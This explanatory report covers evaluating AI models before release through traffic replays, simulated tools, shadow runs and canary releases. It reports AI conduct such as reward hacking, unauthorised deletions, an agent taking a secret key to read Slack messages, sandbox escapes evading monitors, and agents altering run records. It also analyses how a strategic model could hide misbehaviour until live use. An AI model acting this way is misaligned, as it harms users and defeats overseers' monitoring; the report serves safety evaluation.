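The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the replay. The researchers then found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. Both corrections weakened the replay's results, and Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 should not count as confirmatory.

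Only the 6 March forecasts predate the release, and they had no clear advantage over either alternative. Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline, because the researchers converted its scores into live rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 11.4.

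### Calculator hacking

The 21-fold error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, which also provides the best evidence for the audit. If a user asks for 17% of 2,340, a model that does this enters the calculation into its browser tool, gets 397.8, and presents that number as the result of a search. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that the model has learned to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

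Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when GPT-5.1 answered prefixes from GPT-5's conversations. GPT-5's answers didn't have to contain the behaviour, as long as users had asked the kinds of questions that triggered it in GPT-5.1. But the behaviour was common in GPT-5.1, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2. In a service that gives 100 million answers a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700. GPT-5.2's live rate had been 11.0, so the replay predicted a drop of about 85% between the two models, but the rate roughly tripled.

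A replay can reveal a behaviour without accurately estimating its rate. An audit can discover calculator hacking if it appears often enough in the replay to form a recognisable pattern, but predicting its rate requires the replay to trigger it as often as the live service does. The behaviour depends on how the model uses a browser, so even a modest difference between the replay's tools and the real ones could plausibly change the rate a great deal.

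OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. It had substantially changed the replay software by then, and the behaviour may really have disappeared. But the method once badly underestimated the same behaviour, so finding none is weak evidence, at least until someone compares the result with the live rate.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live service, or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own live conversations through GPT-5.4.

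Suppose the live model misbehaves 30 times in 100,000 answers (these numbers are invented). Replaying its own conversations gives 10 per 100,000. The model and the conversations are the same, so the environment must be making the rate three times too low. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gives 15, so the older conversations raise the rate by half. The forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of 2, rather than the environment's factor of 3, because the two errors partly cancel.

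The environment caused most of the error in the researchers' worst forecasts. They suspect this was mainly because they generated answers with different software from the live service, and they have since fixed the mismatch. OpenAI calls the environment's large share of the error good news because it expects improving the environment to be easier than reducing the effect of changing traffic.

That reassurance depends on how similar the new model is to the previous one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products launched a few months apart, so people probably used them in similar ways. If a candidate can do something new, such as operating a user's phone, it will receive requests that no earlier conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such releases. Even for ordinary releases, they now think it may be better to sample only the most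 recent conversations, rather than sampling from a longer period as they did in the study.

Before a release, a team can measure only the error that comes from the replay environment, by replaying the current version on its own traffic. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

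The steps that protect privacy are part of the replay environment and may affect the results. The replay for GPT-5.5 suggested that it fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. A name replaced by the software could easily look like one the model made up. If this affects one model more than the other, comparing their replays doesn't remove the bias.

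### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see its users' conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers got free access to the models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final answers to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The misbehavior rates estimated from these answers differed from live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly ranked which of two models misbehaved more in a category 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

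Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. An auditor could use estimates this accurate to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand answers from one that happens once in a million, but not to confirm a claimed 30% improvement. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, although they long predate that model.

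Outside auditors are also at a disadvantage because many graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's private reasoning, which companies rarely release. When the graders couldn't see this reasoning, the average error in these categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model is less sure than it sounds.

The conversations are also short and old. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks, by one measure 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so a few extreme ratios probably account for it. Still, it makes sense that errors were larger in these six categories,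 because people in 2023 weren't asking ChatGPT to work through a task with a dozen tools.

With public data, unlike private logs, researchers can compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

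This is surprising, because Petri looks for serious failures such as deceiving or undermining human overseers, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations might reveal a general tendency that also affects serious cases. More cautiously, they suggest that ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, determine most of both scores. The second explanation seems more likely, since 10,000 ordinary prompts contain few opportunities to undermine anyone. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A different judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, so the result doesn't rule out that bias.

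### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat answer is fairly safe because the answer is only text. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs programs and contacts other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. By the time of the replay, the files and systems have changed. Giving the candidate access to the real ones could also cause the damage the test is meant to help predict, such as deleted data or leaked passwords.

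Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. It has several aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it can return the same result if the candidate issues the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
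- a searchable database of real tool responses from other conversations
- read-only access to some network services.

The record of the original task also lets the simulator reproduce failures, such as a service that stopped responding. This matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. But the record becomes less useful the further the candidate departs from what the old model did, and the team most needs to test candidates that behave differently.

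The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and the candidate was GPT-5.5. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and replayed endings of each task in random order and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the replay half the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% with all the aids.

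That result applies to one judge and one set of tasks. The researchers had improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still find differences. They also used only tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code, which may leave out the messiest ones. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in replayed and real tasks is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, OpenAI described its rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

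Later system cards report somewhat lower realism:

| Candidate | Judge | How often the judge took the replay for the real one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, in the research study | Based on GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5, in its system card | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |

The simulators may have become less convincing for newer models, or the newer judge may be better at spotting them. OpenAI could find out by having the same judge compare old and new replays.

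### The method in later releases

OpenAI has used replays in several releases since GPT-5.4, though it still called the method experimental for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Replays of internal coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways. People who examined the flagged tasks traced much of the difference to specific habits, which are more useful for a developer to know about than a changed rate. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own or started changing things when the user had only asked a question.

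In July, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to compare the two models. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of answers, up from 0.05%), about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, without adjusting for the number of categories it tested. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the original study, one or two would probably pass by chance.

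The July card should also have compared April's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's live rates. OpenAI writes that it had changed the replay software too much for the comparison to be fair. The changes may well have been improvements, but they left readers without the check that distinguishes this method from an ordinary test. Keeping a copy of the old software and graders until the comparison is done would prevent this.

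The coding replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5. "Serious" here means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using a near-final version, so the prediction was not purely a forecast from the old model's traffic. OpenAI released the model, noting that the absolute rates were low.

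For GPT-6 Astra in September, the replay instead showed a drop in flagged misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is 53% fewer. Because these counts are small, chance alone could put the true drop anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A later appendix reports 42 flags for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 tasks, where the true drop could be as small as 6%.

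Some behaviors got worse, which the totals don't show. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking.

Ordinary tasks also reveal little about how a model behaves in unusual ones. Only 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replayed tasks had serious flags. In a separate test, OpenAI gave it extremely difficult hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. It attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. The two results are consistent, since employees rarely give their coding agent problems that hard, but the replay alone would have given little reason to expect the second result.

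All these counts depend on the monitor. OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 by running it repeatedly on 21 real transcripts that people had judged serious, and the monitor caught them 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had described yet. The monitor still flagged a problem in 95% of serious cases, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. At the time, human reviewers mainly read the cases with serious ratings.

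The Astra comparison has another weakness. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these replays by having the monitor judge the model's written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the 53% drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's tests suggest that the actions alone would be enough for a monitor to flag many severe kinds of misbehaviour, such as highly destructive actions. Running a monitor that sees only the actions over both sets of replays would help show how much of the drop is real.

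## Whether a shadow run can expose strategic behaviour

A replay forecast assumes that the candidate will behave with real users as it did in the replay. This is reasonable for a fault such as inventing facts, which doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking, but it may be false for a strategic model, which could behave differently when it expects nobody to check.

### The trigger has to occur in the run

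A shadow run reveals conditional misbehaviour only as often as the triggering circumstances occur in it. Suppose the trigger is present in a share t of the shadow conversations, the model misbehaves in a share m of those, and graders recognise a share s of the cases. The log then shows misbehaviour at a rate of

t × m × s

The value of t can be very different in live use. A model that leaks customer data whenever it has a real email account might do so in 1 of every 1,000 live conversations. If the shadow run gives it an account that it recognises as simulated, t is zero in that run and the log contains no leaks.

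Bayes' rule gives the amount a clean log should change a team's mind. Suppose the team starts with a 5% suspicion that the candidate is strategic, and thinks a strategic candidate would show it in one conversation in a million. Such a candidate would get through 1 million conversations without showing it about 37% of the time. A candidate that isn't strategic would always get through, so the probability that the candidate is strategic becomes

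(0.05 × 0.37) / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95) ≈ 0.019

The run has lowered the probability that the candidate is strategic from 5% to about 2%, and three million clean conversations would lower it to about 0.3%. But if the trigger can't occur in shadow, a strategic candidate will always pass, just as a non-strategic one does. Its chance of passing is then 1 instead of 0.37, and the probability that the candidate is strategic stays at 5% even after a billion conversations.

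The starting estimate of 5% has to come from evidence outside the shadow run, such as how the developer trained the model or how similar models have behaved. A team that started at 20% would end at about 8% after the same million conversations, and one that started at 1% would end at about 0.4%.

The next table applies the same calculation to models that hold back for different reasons. The rates are invented.

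| When the strategic model misbehaves | Rate in the shadow run | Suspicion after 1 million clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| At random, because it can't tell shadow from live use | 1 in 1 million | 1.9% |
| Only when it takes the conversation for live use, which it does in a tenth of shadow conversations | 1 in 10 million | 4.5% |
| Only when a rare opportunity arises | 1 in 100 million | 4.95% |
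| Only after a date later than the run | 0 | 5% |
| Only after its own earlier actions have had real effects | 0 | 5% |

A chat model could tell shadow from live use more easily later in a conversation. The copy of a user's first message is identical to the original, so nothing in it indicates whether anyone will read the answer. In later turns, a model that can recognise its own style could notice that the earlier answers came from the currently deployed version. In a replay of a past conversation, a model with web search could find another clue in news published after the conversation took place.

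A rare opportunity might be a working administrator password that someone has left in a file. More traffic makes a shadow run more likely to include one, but a model that gets such a chance once in 100 million conversations would still get one about every day in a service that handles that many daily. Behaviour that begins on a certain date is harder to find by waiting. A team can set the clock forward in some of its replays, but it has to guess the date and make the rest of each conversation consistent with it.

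Some misbehaviour takes several steps, each depending on the one before. A coding agent could add a weakness to a program in one task and exploit it in another a week later. In a shadow run, the candidate's code never reaches the real program, so the weakness isn't there to exploit in the later task. The log may still contain the first step, but a grader would have to distinguish it from ordinary bugs. A single act, such as sending private data to an outside address, is easier to catch as long as the model believes the simulated tools are real, because the log records the attempt even when the simulation keeps it from working.

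Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk from misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. It argues that severe, unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". For the context-dependent kind, it mainly claims that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This is consistent with the statistics, because a large body of clean traffic is good evidence against faults that appear everywhere.

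### How well models tell tests from real use

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise a test. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from traditional tests, real ChatGPT use and replays, and asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify each one as a test or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Their reasoning suggests that they relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they mislabelled came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

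The detector mistook replays for tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real use, which means at most about 14% of replays. If a strategic model misbehaved only in conversations this detector would call real, traditional tests would meet that condition at most 1.1% of the time, and replays would meet it at least 86% of the time.

The detector is asked a question, so its answers measure ability. Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2 brought up testing or oversight in its reasoning without being asked. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it stated that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or oversee it, which the researchers call "metagaming", in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.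 In replays, both rates were again within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

This is the best evidence that replays remove the cues by which models recognise tests. But the replays continued GPT-5.2's own past conversations, so the earlier answers were in its own style, which would not be true for a real candidate. Similar rates also don't prove that a model can't tell replays from live use. For example, a detector that looks for exam questions would miss an odd error message that occurs only in replays. The judges that compared real and replayed coding tasks side by side were looking for such differences, and in the later releases they told the two apart somewhat better than chance.

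Real use can also look like a test. In a forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' method, one commenter says models tend to mention a possible evaluation when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. This happens in both real use and replays. The commenter suggests that this explains why replays without simulated tools produced fewer such mentions than real use did.

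Most figures for newer models come only from tests, and they measure different things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's own scores for the same model. The news site Forkast reports figures from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

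| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal activity indicates that the model recognises a test, though its written reasoning doesn't mention it | About 29% of the main behavioural tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | A judge finds that internal recognition of a test shaped a concrete choice | 43% of audit transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release (AISI) | The model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% of runs in one test |
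| GPT-5.5, an early version (Apollo) | The model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 43% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Apollo) | The same | 16% of samples |

The 96% and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, because a model can consider whether it's in a test and then decide that it isn't, or carry on as before. The 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would detect a shadow run that often, because the model had reason to suspect a test in AISI's evaluation. For a shadow run, we would need to know how often the same model raises the question in real conversations and in copies of them. If it did so in nearly all of both, its suspicion couldn't be used to tell them apart.

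Apollo's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model recognised fewer tests, or that it wrote less about the ones it recognised. Anthropic's 29% shows that the second is possible, since researchers found that recognition only by examining the model's internals. A team that searches a shadow log for the word "evaluation" will therefore miss some cases where the model recognised a test.

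### Whether recognising a test changes anything

A model that recognises every test does not undermine a shadow run if it behaves the same way regardless. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often test awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices but offers little on how much it affected them, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look better. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

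OpenAI's results are more mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured greatly raised its success rate if the description was correct and greatly lowered it if the description was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real tasks were those that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

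An informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 is at most weak evidence against this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model an artificial task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. But because the line mentions behaviour, it tells the model what the test is for as well as that it is a test, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose is what matters. The line may also have hinted that the shortcut was off limits. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so peralice calls the findings "very tentative".

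A team can do the same experiment in its shadow run by adding a line about an evaluation to a random half of the copied requests and comparing the two halves. If the candidate behaves better with the line, its good behaviour partly depends on thinking it is being evaluated. Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary traffic, so the samples have to be large. With 100,000 requests in each half, a drop from 30 cases to 15 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. A null result provides little evidence about a model that ignores such lines because it doesn't believe them.

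Confusion between tests and real use can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

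Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting behaviour such as a destructive command in a shadow log as important evidence, even if the candidate concluded in its reasoning that the situation wasn't real. That conclusion is partly true in a shadow run, so a reviewer may be inclined to excuse the command. But the model could draw the same conclusion in live use, where it would be wrong.

### When the evidence is in the model's reasoning

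Many graders infer what a model intended from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Suppose a candidate reviews a program and doesn't report a security hole. If it noted the hole in its reasoning and decided not to mention it, the omission was deliberate, but a grader who can't see the reasoning would take it for an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitors with access to the reasoning can be far more effective than those that see only actions and outputs.

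In the trigger condition, s is lower when graders can't see the candidate's reasoning. If they recognise only a tenth of a strategic candidate's misbehaviour because the rest looks like honest error, 1 million clean conversations lower a 5% suspicion to about 4.5%, instead of 2%. Planting known failures in the log won't give a reliable estimate of s here, because their purpose is probably more obvious than that of a strategic model's failures.

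Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness. They think that models' reasoning still generally reveals intent, but that future models may write less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to obscure their aims. AISI has since measured some of these changes. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

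AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much mathematics unseen could presumably also do a fair amount of planning unseen, though the problems don't test planning directly.

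The researchers also told models to leave a particular subject out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows how well they can do this, not how often they do it in real use. OpenAI found a related effect in its own tests, in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

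Graders that see only a model's actions can also miss misbehaviour. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not what they wrote. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, which suggests that action logs are most useful for catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of work.

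Some of the change seems to come from making models more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

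Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to include as much information as possible about its answer in its written reasoning. The training uses no feedback from monitors, so it doesn't teach the model to get past a particular one. It restored much of the monitors' lost performance on models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it improved predictions of ordinary models' behaviour on three benchmarks. It has not yet been shown to work on a model that has a reason to hide information.

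The incidents so far are also somewhat reassuring. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning in those cases was still transparent. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. However, these are only the incidents that people noticed.

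Regrading a sample of the shadow log without the candidate's reasoning would show how much a result depends on how openly the candidate reasons. The GPT-6 Astra comparison needed the same check.

### Attackers who have never met the candidate

Attackers' strategic behaviour can spoil a shadow run even if the candidate monitor isn't deceiving anyone. Attackers learn from being blocked, and only the current monitor blocks them, so they adapt their attacks to get past it. The shadow run therefore tests the candidate on attacks shaped to beat a different monitor.

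Suppose the current monitor reacts mainly to the names of dangerous chemicals, and attackers have learned to use code words. A candidate that judges the meaning of the whole exchange catches 70% of these attacks in shadow, while the current monitor catches 40%. Once the candidate starts blocking, code words stop working. Attackers try other methods, such as spreading a request over several conversations, and the candidate's recall might fall to 45% even though the candidate itself hasn't changed.

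A side-by-side comparison is unfair to the current monitor because attackers have practised against it and not against the candidate. After switching to the candidate, the team can leave the old monitor running in shadow for a few weeks. If the old monitor catches a larger share of attacks than it did before the switch, part of the candidate's lead came from attackers having adapted to the old monitor.

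The log can also hide a weakness in the candidate. If the current monitor is very good at stopping one kind of attack, people stop trying it, and the shadow run contains almost no examples. The candidate could be unable to stop that attack, and nobody would notice until people learned that it works again. Testing the candidate on stored examples of old attacks is a better check for this than a longer run.

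Persistence matters even if an attacker learns nothing from each failure. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of attempts, and each rewording has an independent 2% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and can then reuse the working version or share it. In a shadow log, the same monitor has a recall of 98%, which sounds much safer. Users rarely reword a request 50 times to get past a monitor that hasn't blocked them.

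The AI Security Institute's experience suggests that a determined attacker usually gets through. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A monitor that has run silently for a month may never have faced even an hour of such determined attack.

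Evidence about resistance to attack therefore has to come from people who can see whether the candidate blocked them, as Anthropic's red-teamers could. How quickly attackers learn also depends on the form of enforcement. They can learn from an instant refusal which wording failed. An alert sent only to the company's staff reveals less, but it also lets the answer through.

### How far realism helps

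Shadow evidence about a model is strongest when the candidate can't tell the shadow run from live use, because it then has to follow the same policy in both. If it misbehaves, some of the misbehaviour ends up in the log. If it holds back whenever it might be being tested, it also holds back with real users, which is most of what the team wanted. The team doesn't need to know whether the model is strategic in either case. No test made of invented scenarios offers this advantage, but the detector results suggest that replays of ordinary chat come fairly close to being indistinguishable from live use.

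But removing the signs of a test isn't enough, because a model could wait for proof that it is in live use. Such proof is easy to find after a release. News sites announce the new model, users call it by name and paste in answers it gave them the day before, and a file it edited last week still contains the edit. A genuine shadow run takes place before any of this evidence exists, so a model that waited for it before misbehaving would pass even if every conversation were realistic.

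A team can fake some of the proof that the candidate has been released by adding a news story about the release to a few thousand replays, or by having a simulated user quote one of the candidate's earlier answers. Each fake lets the team test one more possible trigger. It also makes the replay less like real traffic and adds a clue that the model could use to recognise the test, so the team should report these results separately from its forecasts for normal use.

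The team also has to decide how likely each kind of strategic model is. Suppose it splits the original 5% equally between a model that can't tell shadow from live use and would misbehave once in a million conversations, and one that waits for something the run can't contain. After 1 million clean conversations, the total probability is about 3.5%, and the model that waits accounts for nearly three quarters of it. However long the run stays clean, the total never falls below about 2.6%.

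## Giving the candidate a small share of live traffic

A canary release provides evidence that a shadow run can't, because the candidate's outputs have real effects. Users reply to its answers, act on them and come back the next day. A coding agent's edits stay in the real program, so a model that waits for its earlier work to take effect before acting can find that work in place. If the candidate is a monitor, the team can see how people react when it blocks them.

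The candidate's mistakes have real consequences on live traffic, so it starts with a small share. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests serves 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail.

### Google's procedure

The team first divides the traffic between a canary group, which gets the candidate, and a control group, which gets the current version. A chat company should assign users, rather than individual requests, to these groups. Otherwise the candidate might answer a user's first question and the current version might answer the second, and the candidate's answer would influence a conversation that counts towards the control group.

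The two groups should differ only in the version they get. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe a tool from Google and Netflix that compares the candidate with newly started copies of the current version. Servers that have just started can behave differently from ones that have run for weeks, and using new copies keeps that difference from being mistaken for a fault in the candidate.

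Next, the team picks its metrics. For a web service, Google prefers tracking failed requests and slow responses over processor use, which can rise without affecting anyone. The team has to record its metrics separately for each group, because a 20% failure rate in a small canary can look like ordinary noise in the combined figures. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the team counts errors over the past hour, the count also includes errors from before the canary began.

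The team then compares the groups over the same period. Google warns against switching everyone to the new version and comparing the results with earlier ones, because time is one of the biggest causes of change. After a Monday release, for example, the team would be comparing a working day with the weekend before it.

Finally, the team advances, holds or rolls back the release. Kayenta combines the metrics into a score from 0 to 100. The release continues if the score is good and is rolled back if it is bad. If the score is marginal, a person can make the decision. Google suggests first checking a very small group for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then using larger groups for metrics that need more data.

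For a monitor, the team can also run the candidate silently on the control group. Suppose it flags 0.05% of exchanges in that group and 0.08% in the canary group, where it blocks them. The extra flags probably come from blocked people trying again. A shadow run can't measure this effect because it doesn't block anyone.

Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how hard it is to separate the effects of overlapping changes. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, and each degraded it for some users. The changes affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback. It has since promised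 that any change that might make the tool less capable will get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before it spreads.

### Worse than the control, or unhealthy

Google automates much of this with its Canary Analysis Service (CAS). *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. CAS is designed to answer "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" rather than to establish whether the canary is healthy.

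Health is hard to define for thousands of different services. A two-second response might be excellent for one and terrible for another, and normal response times change through the day. With a control group, nobody has to write down a standard for each service, because the new version is compared with the old one. If a shared database slows both groups by a second, the difference between them stays about the same, and CAS doesn't count the slowdown against the new version. The comparison also helps in deciding whether to roll back, since rolling back only helps if the old version is better.

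CAS returns a pass or a fail, and one failed check fails the whole evaluation. It gives no confidence score, because every release tool would need its own rule for acting on one. In practice, it needs at least five minutes of data.

Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that a relative comparison works very badly for a metric that is usually zero, and the count of a chat model's worst failures is usually zero. If the control group has no cases of detailed help with a weapon and the canary has one, a statistical test will find no significant difference. The team should set a fixed rule that a single confirmed case stops the release. A relative comparison also passes a candidate that shares a fault with the current version.

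People can weaken the system as well. CAS learns what is normal from earlier releases, so an engineer who keeps retrying a faulty release can eventually train it to accept the fault. Davidovič and Beyer also report incidents in which engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

### How many conversations the comparison needs

Suppose the current model gives a harmful answer in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the team wants to detect a candidate that does so in 20. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real doubling. For rare failures, each group needs about

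n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

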